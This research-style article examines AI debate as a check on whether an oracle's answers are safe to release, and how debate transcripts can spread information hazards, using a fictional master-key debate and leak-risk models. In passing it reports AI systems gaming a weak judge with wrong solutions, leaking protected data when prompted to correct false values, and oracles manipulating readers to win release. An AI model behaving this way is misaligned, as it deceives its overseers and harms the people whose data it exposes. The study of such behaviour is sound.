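# Exposure of judges and transcripts to hazardous content when AI systems debate whether an answer is dangerous

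## Oracle answers, debate and information hazards

In AI safety research, a debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides who won. The judge may be a person, a panel or another AI model, and will usually know less than the debaters. Researchers proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. For example, a debate could help decide whether an AI's answer is too dangerous to release. But the debater who argues that the answer is dangerous may have to explain how someone could misuse it, which exposes the judge to the explanation and leaves it in the transcript.

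### Oracles and the decision to release

The answers being debated come from an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Confinement stops an oracle from acting directly, but it doesn't control what people do after reading its answers.

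*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) mainly addresses the risk that an oracle will manipulate its readers, through bribery, blackmail or feigned benevolence, or word its answers to bring about its own release. The paper's *counterfactual oracle* is certain to shut down before anyone reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from manipulative wording. A *low-bandwidth oracle* can only pick from a limited set of outputs that people already know or strongly suspect to be safe.

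An oracle with no bad motives can also do harm by giving a correct answer that has a harmful use. The counterfactual design does not change that danger. The low-bandwidth design removes it, but only by excluding every answer that nobody thought of in advance, and people would want an oracle for those answers. Asking what the user wanted the answer for also settles little. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes advice that gives an apparent defender enough information to sabotage the attacker, which reverses the two users' roles.

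Somebody has to read an oracle's answer and decide whether to release or withhold it, often without fully understanding it. If people could easily work out the answer and all its implications, they would have had little reason to ask.

Something close to this happened in November 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave several outside cryptographers a set of AI-generated results on lattice cryptography two weeks before publishing them. Lattice cryptography is the basis of much of the encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports the cryptographers' conclusion that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current US standards than the best earlier attacks. Even against the smallest versions of those standards, it would need far more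 than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. The cryptographers were specialists judging a result in their own field, but they still relied on AI models to help optimise the attack for this estimate. They also expected the attack to improve soon, so their reassurance applies only to the version they assessed.

### The debate procedure

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for judges in this position. The simplest version works as follows.

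1. Both debaters see a question, $q$.
2. Each debater states an answer, $a_0$ and $a_1$.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_{n-1}$, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. The instruction to the judge might be to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The reward is zero-sum. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

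Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind.

When a debate is about whether an oracle's answer is safe to release, the *defender* argues that it is safe and the *critic* argues that it is dangerous. The *verdict* is the judge's decision to release or withhold the answer, not including the reasons for it. These roles are fixed, whereas in the original game both debaters could make the same claim and nobody had to lie. The critic therefore has to find something alarming to say even about a harmless answer.

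Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method. After training, the model can answer without a debate or a judge. But developers can also use debate to review individual answers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) that uses debate for both training and review. Developers train a model by debate and then consult a copy of it that answers questions but cannot run code. Every answer from that copy goes through a debate on a question such as "is this answer true?", and the model continues to train on the results. Another copy works in an isolated data centre and sends out research papers. These face a stricter check, since developers use a paper only if it survives several separate debates.

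### Why a weak judge might be enough

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies gives the opponent a way to win, and both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in an argument once a debater has pointed it out. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

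For example, Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which are too many for the judge to count. She also gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half Bob picks, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime. Until then, the judge only adds and subtracts, following one path through a huge tree of possible arguments.

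Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to make the general point. They replaced the judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Alone, $H$ can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI supplies an argument $x$ for $H$ to check, the two together can settle statements of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which make up the class NP. If an opponent can then give any reply $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. With polynomially many alternating turns, perfect debaters can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class includes perfect play in any board game of polynomial length. The researchers called this an analogy. It assumes perfect debaters and leaves open whether people are good enough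 judges.

The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a deliberately weak judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, which made the judge's task easier than in a debate in words.

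Results from 2026 are more informative and give the idea qualified support. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics. The model wrote a solution, the same model in a second role attacked it, and a weaker model judged. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge able to distinguish right from wrong solutions for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy on held-out problems from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training against the correct answers. These results depended on limiting the critic to at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and won almost every time because the judge favoured length.

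Human judges have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. Verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), and the devices could help the wrong side as well as the right one. The test was hard on debate because the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, and left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody in the debate could point out the device. Still, 8.6 points is a large shift for style to cause. A critic who argues that an answer is dangerous may win partly on delivery, and a weak judge probably needs rules that restrain both debaters.

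### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and mistakes but includes true information that has not leaked yet. Bostrom wanted to catalogue these harms and deliberately did not estimate how common or serious they are, so fitting one of his types is not by itself a reason to keep information secret.

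Five of the types matter for debates about dangerous answers, and a school exam can illustrate them all. A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the answer key. An *idea hazard* needs no such details, because once pupils hear that the teacher reuses old exams with the numbers changed, a diligent one can reconstruct most of the next exam. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.

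An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to information that is already available. For example, a teacher who spends unusually long on one chapter of a textbook shows pupils what to revise, even though they all own the book. Bostrom reasons that anyone who wants to do harm faces a vast search for the best method, and that a pointer shortens the search. He therefore rejects the argument that public information is always safe to discuss. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire by suggesting that it is valuable.

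Governments faced this problem in December 2026, after AI companies had privately told US officials about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use. As Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026), the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre declined to name the algorithms but confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He said there was no immediate threat and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote that the people who know the details have, as he understands it, sworn to keep quiet, leaving everyone else to work from "breadcrumbs". US officials could hardly stay silent while urging the operators of sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster, but warning those operators also tells attackers that there is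 something to find.

A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can copy, often without anyone explaining why it works. A younger pupil who watches an older one charm a supervisor into giving extra time learns both the tactic and the manner that makes it work. Bostrom had in mind bad role models and firms that copy another firm's working methods and organisation.

The last type, the *knowing-too-much hazard*, endangers the person who has the information. The school secretary who typed the exam has done nothing wrong, but pupils now have a reason to pester her, and she will be an obvious suspect if the questions leak. Bostrom's own examples are grimmer, such as the people who were in grave danger because they knew that Stalin's second wife had not died of appendicitis, as officially claimed. A judge who has just learned how to misuse an oracle's answer faces risks similar to the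 secretary's, or worse.

### When the evidence is dangerous

The most convincing evidence a judge can see that an answer is dangerous is often an account of how somebody could use it to do harm. If that account is true, it is itself an information hazard. A critic may therefore persuade the judge to withhold the answer by saying something just as harmful, or even more harmful, since people who read the answer alone might never have noticed the danger.

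The literature on debate rarely discusses this. Irving and colleagues discussed ten reasons to worry about their proposal, from biased judges to unstable training. The closest is that a debater might use text to talk a person into doing something dangerous, which concerns manipulation rather than true but harmful facts. Elsewhere they remarked that if one debater constructs an answer with bad consequences, the other can "safely warn" the judge while most of the answer stays hidden, but they did not ask what the warning would have to contain. In UK AISI's sketch, the debaters argue over whether an answer is true, but a true answer can still be dangerous. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) comes closer to the problem. Its list of possible extensions to a formal model of debate includes a two-sentence entry on experiments with "dangerous side-effects", which would sometimes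 bypass the debate and set the debaters' payoffs directly.

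## Why an argument that an answer is dangerous can contain the danger

Suppose a locksmith asks an oracle for a better way to replace worn keys, because direct copies of them tend to stick. The oracle gives a procedure for working out a key's original shape. The answer doesn't mention burglary, and a judge who reads it sees only a useful locksmithing technique. But on one common model of lock (the model and its flaw are fictional), the same procedure also yields a master key that opens every door in the building.

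### The key-cutting debate

The critic first argues that the answer is dangerous because it could help burglars. The defender replies that any improvement in key cutting could help burglars, and that locksmiths still do their work despite that risk. This is a good reply, and the judge would release the answer if the debate ended there.

The critic says that the procedure yields a master key. The defender says that nobody can make a master key without a master to copy. The critic replies that for one model of lock an ordinary tenant's key is enough, and names the model. The defender says that an ordinary key carries no information about the master. The critic says that on this model it does, and points out which part of the key to look at. The defender accepts that, but says it leaves thousands of possible master keys, far too many to try. The critic explains how to rule out nearly all of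 them. The defender says that this would take more precise measurements than anyone could get from a worn key. The critic answers that the oracle's procedure supplies the precision, and gives the setting to use. The defender says that the finished key would jam. The critic agrees that it would unless whoever cuts it makes one small correction, and describes the correction.

The judge now has good reason to withhold the answer. But the transcript includes the lock, the key to start from, the part of it that matters, the way to narrow down the possibilities, the setting and the correction. A burglar could get the whole method by copying out the critic's replies in order.

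The defender did a lot to bring this about. Each time it denied the danger, it named an obstacle that a burglar would have run into, and its opponent explained how to get past it, much as two burglars would if they were planning the job together.

### Why the critic has to be specific

A sensible judge gives a vague warning no weight, since the critic has to call even harmless answers dangerous. Write $D$ for "the answer is dangerous" and $w$ for what the critic says. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after hearing the critic are

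$$\frac{P(D \mid w)}{P(\neg D \mid w)} = \frac{P(w \mid D)}{P(w \mid \neg D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)}.$$

If the critic says "this is dangerous" every time, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the judge learns nothing. A specific claim can tell the judge more, because the defender can refute it if it is false. Suppose that one answer in fifty is dangerous, and that a specific claim survives the defender's reply for 80% of dangerous answers and 2% of harmless ones. The fraction is then 40, and the chance that the answer is dangerous rises from 2% to about 45%. A very cautious judge might withhold the answer then. A judge who wants to be fairly sure will ask for more, and a second, equally good and independent claim raises the chance to 97%. These numbers are illustrative, but the critic has a reason to be specific whatever the numbers are, because the judge learns most from claims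 the critic could not have made about a harmless answer, and those are usually the details.

The rules of debate also lead the critic to give more detail. Irving and colleagues wanted each debate to follow a single line of argument, so a debater who switches to a different argument loses. When the defender denies that an ordinary key is enough, the critic has to defend that claim in more detail rather than raise another worry about the oracle's answer. The debate doesn't end when the judge feels sure, and a defender that gives up loses, so it has nothing to lose by denying another claim.

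The researchers illustrated this narrowing with a game in which two players argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, and each player may reveal one pixel of it. The honest player says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. The liar says that the green is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player reveals. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult. Revealing a pixel of a cat is harmless, but the key-cutting debate ends by revealing the correction that stops the key from jamming.

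Some experimental evidence suggests that a false statement draws out the true one. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave language models the invented records of three people and told them never to disclose one person's data to another. When a user asked directly for another person's identity number and diagnosis, the two sizes of Apertus, an open Swiss model, disclosed protected data in 26% and 4% of cases. When the user instead stated a wrong value and asked the model to correct it, they did so in 96% and 95% of cases. An explicit rule against correcting such values lowered these rates only to 93% and 88%.

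A defender's denial resembles that wrong value, and the critic has a stronger motive to correct it than a polite assistant does. But models varied widely in how often they corrected the value. Google's Gemma 4 models almost never did, and the explicit rule cut one Qwen model's rate from 66% to 21%. So a model can learn to leave a false statement uncorrected, though a critic that did so would usually lose the debate.

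Debate is also supposed to make hard things easy to follow. In the prime-counting example, the debaters narrow the dispute until the judge only has to check one number. In the key-cutting debate, the critic divides a burglary into steps small enough for a layperson to see that each one works. A layperson could then use those steps as instructions for the burglary.

The reward does not discourage the critic from disclosing hazardous details. A critic receives the same reward for winning with a hint as for winning with full instructions, so if full instructions raise the chance of winning by even one percentage point, training favours them. Developers could penalise disclosure, but this would make the critic somewhat less persuasive. Irving and colleagues noted that a losing debater has reason to gamble, because a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one. Their concern was lying, but a losing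 critic could also gamble by disclosing something worse than it otherwise would.

### What the defender gives away

The defender can also reveal hazardous information, even when it is right. Suppose the master key does jam, and the critic knows of no correction. To show that the misuse fails, the defender explains which cut is at fault and what it catches on. This persuades the judge, who releases the answer. The key-cutting procedure is now public, and anyone who obtains the transcript can identify the only flaw left to fix.

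A debate about whether an answer is dangerous will often reveal hazardous information, because an honest explanation of why something fails usually provides most of what is needed to fix it. Reviewers can also produce such information without a debate, as cryptographers did when they improved an attack to estimate its cost. The leak is easy to overlook after a verdict to release the answer, because the transcript then looks like the record of a false alarm. People may handle it carelessly, whereas a verdict to withhold would give everyone reason to treat it as dangerous.

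A defender could say that the misuse would fail without explaining why, but the judge would then have as little reason to believe the defender as to believe a critic who gives vague warnings. Declining to explain can also reveal information. In one of Otroshi Shahreza's tests, a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. One of the Qwen models, reasoning before it replied, refused to answer for 75% of the people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who did not. Most of the remaining people without a diagnosis got a plain "no", so a refusal hinted at a diagnosis. Similarly, a defender that declines to explain only when the flaw is easy to repair would hint that it is. To avoid this, the defender would have to decline just as often when it has nothing to hide.

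### How much the argument adds

The key-cutting answer is a *hidden hazard*, a danger that a reader would not notice without an explanation. Other answers are dangerous in different ways, and what the debate adds depends on the kind of danger.

Sometimes the danger is plain in the answer. If the oracle had replied with a recipe for master keys, the critic would only need to point to it. The judge would already have seen the recipe, so the argument would add little. It could still reveal more if the defender claimed that the recipe wouldn't work, because the critic would then have to correct any mistakes in it. A defender with no better argument might well say this.

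When a hazard is hidden, the argument supplies nearly all of the dangerous information. A thousand locksmiths could use the oracle's answer for years without thinking of master keys. One of them might eventually work it out, which is a reason to withhold the answer, but the transcript states it outright. Debate exposes the judge most in these cases, but they are also where it is most useful as a safety check, because a judge without help would miss a hidden hazard, whereas anyone can see that a recipe for master keys is dangerous.

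In a third group of cases, the answer is dangerous only in combination with other knowledge. Suppose the procedure yields a master key only for someone who also has a table from an old trade catalogue. The answer and the catalogue are each harmless alone. To show the danger, the critic has to cite the table and explain how it combines with the answer. The transcript may then be the only document that contains both pieces and the connection between them. Someone who owns the catalogue learns only the connection, and someone who has never heard of it also learns where to look. A judge can't avoid this by keeping the catalogue out of the debate, because the critic can't show the danger without it.

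AI models seem to be good at making such connections. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether AI agents combine separate fragments of information into a conclusion that invades someone's privacy. Across 4,000 outputs from four models with their reasoning switched on, 82.4% of the written reasoning and 81.4% of the final answers contained a leak. Models are worse at recognising when the result is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a text. Two versions of a small model, each with extra safety training for reasoning, still gave unsafe responses in 18% and 45% of cases.

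Both studies supplied fragments that were meant to fit together, so the rates would be lower if a model had to find the fragments itself. Still, a capable critic will probably find real dangers of this kind, and it may spell out a combination before recognizing how dangerous the combination is.

### Objections

One objection is that the critic could name only the kind of harm, saying for example that the answer helps people get into buildings without permission, and leave out how. People can tell a general remark from a usable detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, sorted the written reasoning of AI models into three levels, which were safe, potentially harmful and harmful. *Potentially harmful* reasoning hints at a method but lacks the specifics needed to carry it out, and *harmful* reasoning includes them. Three specialists independently labelled the test set and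 reached an agreement score of 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rule limiting the critic to general remarks would therefore be workable, though not precise.

A critic who names only the general category of danger can win the debate when the danger is plain, because the judge can check the category against the answer. When the hazard is hidden, the judge reads a procedure for copying worn keys and doesn't see how it could help a burglar. If the defender denies that it could, the category gives the critic nothing to rebut the denial with. Critics can also find a category for almost any answer, since better maps help smugglers and better glue helps forgers. A general remark may also reveal more than it seems to. "This yields a master key" contains no operational detail, but it is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, because a competent locksmith who hears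 it knows what to look for. Arguing by category does reduce exposure, but it works best when the danger is already plain and there is least to expose.

Another objection is that a lay judge lacks the skill to misuse what they hear. Irving and colleagues gave an example that supports this. Suppose both debaters agree on three statements about "free functors" and "left adjoints", terms from an abstract branch of mathematics, but disagree about whether a fourth is true. A judge with some basic mathematics can see that the fourth follows from the other three without knowing what a free functor is. They also considered judges who can follow only a few statements at a time in a long debate. Such a judge could reach a correct verdict on a dangerous chemical process, for example, without being able to describe the process afterward.

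That offers real protection for some subjects, but it has limits. Irving and colleagues worried that people might not judge well this way. If they can't, the debaters will have to explain the terms, and the judge will come to understand more. Most misuse also takes less skill than category theory, and an AI assistant can now supply much of the skill a layperson lacks. Most importantly, the judge's ignorance doesn't make the transcript safe, because an expert may read it later. If the judge is an AI model, it may know too much to count as a layperson.

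Finally, a debate can do further damage even though the judge has already read the answer. It does almost none when the danger is plain, but when the hazard is hidden, the debate can show the judge how the text could be used. The judge in the key-cutting debate had read the oracle's whole answer and, before the debate, would have been willing to send it to a trade magazine.

People who read the argument may not have seen the whole answer. If most of a long answer stays hidden from the judge, as Irving and colleagues proposed, the critic picks out the parts that matter most for the judge to read. The transcript may also reach people who never saw the answer, such as auditors who check the judge's decisions. After a verdict to withhold, the operator might delete the answer but keep the transcript as the justification, even though the transcript could be more dangerous.

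### Harmful reasoning behind harmless answers

Researchers do not appear to have measured how much hazardous information a debate about a dangerous answer reveals. The closest evidence comes from *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought, or *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Developers often show the trace to users or keep it in logs. Several groups have checked whether the trace contains harmful material when the answer is harmless or a refusal.

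An argument that an answer is dangerous often contains the danger itself. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, gave harmful requests to the DeepSeek-R1 family of models and had an automatic classifier rate the reasoning and the answer separately. Unsafe reasoning came with a safe answer in 22.4% of responses to one set of requests and 8.1% of responses to a set of disguised requests. As a share of the safe answers alone, those figures are about 35% and 14%. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, repeated the test on one small model from the same family, with GPT-4o as the rater, and got 25.2% and 15.0% of responses on two sets of requests. On the first of those sets, more than half of the safe answers followed unsafe reasoning. The exact percentages are unreliable because the raters make mistakes (GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 85% of a sample of reasoning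 traces), but two groups using different raters both found a large effect.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a larger collection. They gave 1,993 prompts, 57% of them unsafe, to four small models and kept 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three other AI models labelled each part by majority vote, and people stepped in where the models could not quote evidence for a label. This process labelled 46% of the reasoning traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. These totals are high partly because two of the four models had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. The totals also don't show how often unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer, since the unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers could come from the same responses or from different ones. In one case, a user asked how to get a prohibited item past airport security, and the model described ways to conceal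 the item in its reasoning before refusing to answer.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. In the more serious one, the model works out how to do what the user asked, notices at the end that it shouldn't help, and refuses, but its written reasoning already contains the method. In the other, the model notices the danger early and looks for a safer way to respond, mentioning only general information along the way. The second pattern modestly supports arguing by category, because it shows that a model can recognise some dangers without first working out the details. But the users in these tests mostly asked explicitly for something harmful, which made the danger easy to recognise.

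*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted all 56,931 sentences in 1,018 reasoning traces by what each sentence does. Li and colleagues had already labelled these traces harmful or potentially harmful. An AI model did most of the sorting, working from examples that people had labelled. About 39% of the sentences supplied harmful knowledge, and 14% divided the task into parts. Some 4% named an obstacle and found a way round it, as the critic does in every reply of the key-cutting debate. Because the traces were chosen for being harmful or potentially harmful, these figures describe what harmful reasoning contains, not how common it is.

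They also found seven requests on which two models received different overall safety labels. In two of them, the response labeled safer had the larger share of harmful sentences (62.5% against 41.7% in one case). Seven requests is a very small sample, but these two cases are a reason not to judge a record by its overall label.

Automatic filters have trouble with this material as well. Li and colleagues collected 9,200 pairs of requests and reasoning traces from eight models. In a pilot study, they tested six existing moderation tools on 800 answers and 800 traces. They scored the tools by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a tool catches most of the harmful items and raises few false alarms. Every tool did worse on reasoning than on answers, by up to 35.2 points. A safe conclusion at the end of a long trace tended to mislead the tools. A small model that the researchers trained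 for the purpose scored 91.8 on traces from open models and 81.4 on traces from commercial ones, so the existing tools probably do poorly because of their training. A filter for debate transcripts would likely need training on debates.

Studies of confidential information avoid the problem of unreliable raters, because the researchers plant a secret and then search for it. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, between 3% and 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, contained protected records in the reasoning but not in the answer. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never disclosed a password to unauthorised users in its answers, but often did in the summaries of its reasoning. Instructions don't reliably prevent this. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models told to write placeholders instead of personal data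 in their reasoning still used at least one real item between 19% and 78% of the time.

Reasoning traces and debates are both text that a model produces on the way to a decision, and training usually rewards the outcome and ignores that text. As a result, the text can contain dangerous content even when the decision is safe.

Debates differ greatly from a model reasoning alone, though, in ways that could make their transcripts more or less hazardous. A model that reasons alone has no opponent to demand specifics and no lay judge to convince, and its traces wander and contradict themselves, whereas a critic's replies are orderly and clear. A debate transcript should therefore be worse, with far more than 4% of its sentences devoted to getting round obstacles. But the models in these studies were often trying to comply with the request, while a critic is trying to stop the release of an answer,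 which could make its replies less hazardous. Most of the models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The percentages therefore can't serve as estimates for debates. None of these studies tested a hidden hazard either, where the request and the answer both look innocent and only the argument between the debaters is dangerous.

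## How exposure adds up, and when a review does more harm than good

The burglary method in the key-cutting transcript does no damage while only the judge knows it. The danger is that a burglar learns it, and the chance of that depends on how many people know the method, how many records contain it, and for how long.

### How the argument gets out

Judges may reveal hazardous content carelessly or for money, or use it themselves, and nobody can make them forget it. Support staff are easier to overlook, but a panel of three may need a technician, a clerk, a lawyer and an interpreter, any of whom might hear enough of the argument to repeat it.

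Records include the transcript, its backups, the judges' notes and any copy that developers keep as training data. A thief can take a record without knowing any of the judges, and gets the critic's exact words rather than what a judge remembers of them.

The news that a review took place can do harm even if nobody repeats the argument. A burglar who hears that a panel withheld an answer about worn keys now knows where to look. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The news can also spread before any announcement, as rumours did before the cryptography statements of December 2026. A long series of verdicts reveals more than a single one.

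### A simple leak model

Suppose that $n$ people know the argument and that each has the same chance $r$ of leaking it in any year, whatever the others do. One person stays silent for a year with probability $1-r$. All of them stay silent for $t$ years with probability $(1-r)^{nt}$, so the chance of at least one leak is

$$L = 1-(1-r)^{nt}.$$

If $r$ is 0.1% and $t$ is ten years, the chance of a leak is about 11% with twelve people and about 3% with three. When the chance is this small, it is roughly $r$ times the number of person-years, so cutting the panel by three-quarters cuts the risk by almost as much. Support staff count towards $n$ too, so $n$ is twelve for a panel of three with nine helpers.

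If the transcript has a 0.5% chance of leaking each year, through theft or a mistake, it adds as much risk as five more people. With three judges and that transcript, the chance of a leak over ten years is about 7.7%. Dropping one judge would lower this only to 6.8%, while destroying the transcript would lower it to 3%.

The risk also grows with the number of debates. Suppose an operator reviews a thousand answers, of which ten are dangerous, and the judges catch 95% of the dangerous ones. If a new panel of three hears each debate, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the nine or ten arguments that exposed a dangerous answer leaks within ten years. If the same three people hear every debate, the chance falls back to 3%, but one judge who talks can give away all of the arguments at once. The average number of leaked arguments is the same either way, so an operator who mainly fears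 one very large leak should prefer new panels.

News of the review doesn't fit the formula, because it can spread however few people hear the debate.

### What past leaks suggest about the rate

Nobody has measured $r$ for people who judge dangerous answers. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) made the best-known attempt to estimate a rate for secrets in general. He wanted to show that a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed. His formula gives almost the same results as the one above when the group's size is constant and the rate is low.

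Grimes estimated a yearly rate of exposure per person from three secrets that insiders at American institutions had exposed: the National Security Agency's (NSA) mass surveillance of internet users; the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin was known to cure it; and the Federal Bureau of Investigation's (FBI) use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards from there.

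| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

The highest of these rates is a quarter of the 0.1% used above, and it would give about a 2.9% chance that at least one of twelve people leaks within ten years.

But Grimes deliberately chose inputs that made the rates low. He counted the entire NSA staff, although he thought far fewer knew about the programme, and 500 FBI forensic staff, although only 28 people worked on the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead of 500 gives a rate of about 0.44% a year, and a group of twelve would then have a 41% chance of a leak within ten years.

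Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects to this headcount because an institution's size has little to do with how many of its people could discover a given secret. He also points out that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the secrets that never did. Counting too many people makes the estimated rate too low, and leaving out secrets that were kept makes it too high. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought his low estimates more than made up for the second. That is plausible for the NSA, but there is no way to check it.

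The three cases also differ from a panel of judges in ways that matter more than the arithmetic. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret in the usual sense. Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in the wrongdoing, but had discovered it and objected. A judge who withholds a burglary method has no wrongdoing to expose, and is more likely to leak through carelessness, vanity or greed. Robbins (2017) notes in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the data also include no groups of ten or twenty people, which is the size that matters here.

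The original paper also contained a mathematical error. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reader, nmrqip, pointed out that the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall as members of the group died, which is impossible. Grimes fixed this in a published *Correction* (2016) and used the general formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The error does not affect a group of constant size. For a panel whose members die, the exponent $nt$ becomes the total number of years that they live with the secret. Robbins adds that even this can understate the risk, because people find papers in attics after the owner has died.

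The remaining formula is standard probability, but nobody knows the rate it uses. It shows that exposure grows with the number of people and years, and readers can use it to compare panels, but a figure such as 11% depends on the assumed rate.

### Releasing, discarding or reviewing

An operator with an unread answer has three choices. It can release the answer without a review, discard it unread, or hold a debate and follow the verdict. Discarding gives no benefit and does no harm, so its value is zero. The other two depend on these quantities, with made-up values for illustration:

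| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | chance that the answer is dangerous | 1% |
| $V$ | value of the answer if it is safe | 1 |
| $H$ | harm if a dangerous answer is released | 1,000 |
| $s$ | share of dangerous answers that the judge catches | 95% |
| $f$ | share of safe answers that the judge withholds by mistake | 10% |
| $k$ | harm of a leaked argument, relative to $H$ | 1 |

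Releasing the answer without a review is worth $(1-p)V - pH$ on average. A review is worth

$$(1-p)(1-f)V - p\,[(1-s)+sLk]\,H.$$

The first term is the value of the safe answers that get through. The bracket covers the two ways a dangerous answer can still do harm. Either the judge misses it, or the judge catches it and the argument leaks. A review therefore beats discarding the answer when

$$(1-p)(1-f)V > p\,[(1-s)+sLk]\,H.$$

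With the values in the table and a leak rate of 0.1% a year for ten years, the left side is 0.89. The right side is 1.57 for twelve judges, so the review does more harm than good. For three judges it is 0.78, so the review is worth holding. The review is still worth holding with four judges, but not with five.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Release unreviewed | −9.01 |
| Review with twelve judges | −0.68 |
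| Discard unread | 0 |
| Review with three judges | +0.11 |

The twelve-judge review is much better than releasing everything, but discarding the answer would have been better still. An operator who compares the review only with releasing everything will miss this and consider the review a success.

A review is worth holding only when the answer is neither almost certainly safe nor too likely to be dangerous, so the operator needs a rough estimate of the danger beforehand. With three judges and the other values unchanged, a review is the best choice if the chance of danger is between about 1 in 9,200 and 1 in 88. Below that range, the losses from false alarms outweigh the benefit of the review, and the operator should release the answer without one. Above it, the operator should discard the answer without a review. With twelve judges, the upper limit falls to about 1 in 176.

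Review by three judges is only slightly better than discarding the answers if the judges catch 95% of the dangerous ones, and it is worse if they catch 93%. At 90%, it is worse even with perfect secrecy, because the harm from the missed dangerous answers alone exceeds the value of the safe ones. The rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues tested moved verdicts by much more than two points, so a drop from 95% to 93% is plausible. A smaller panel could also judge less well than a larger one. Three judges do less harm than twelve as long as they catch at least 87% of the dangerous answers, but they need to catch about 94% to do better than discarding.

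The leak rate matters just as much. Twelve judges pass at the highest rate Grimes estimated, but even one judge narrowly fails at 0.44%, the rate that comes from counting only the hair analysts.

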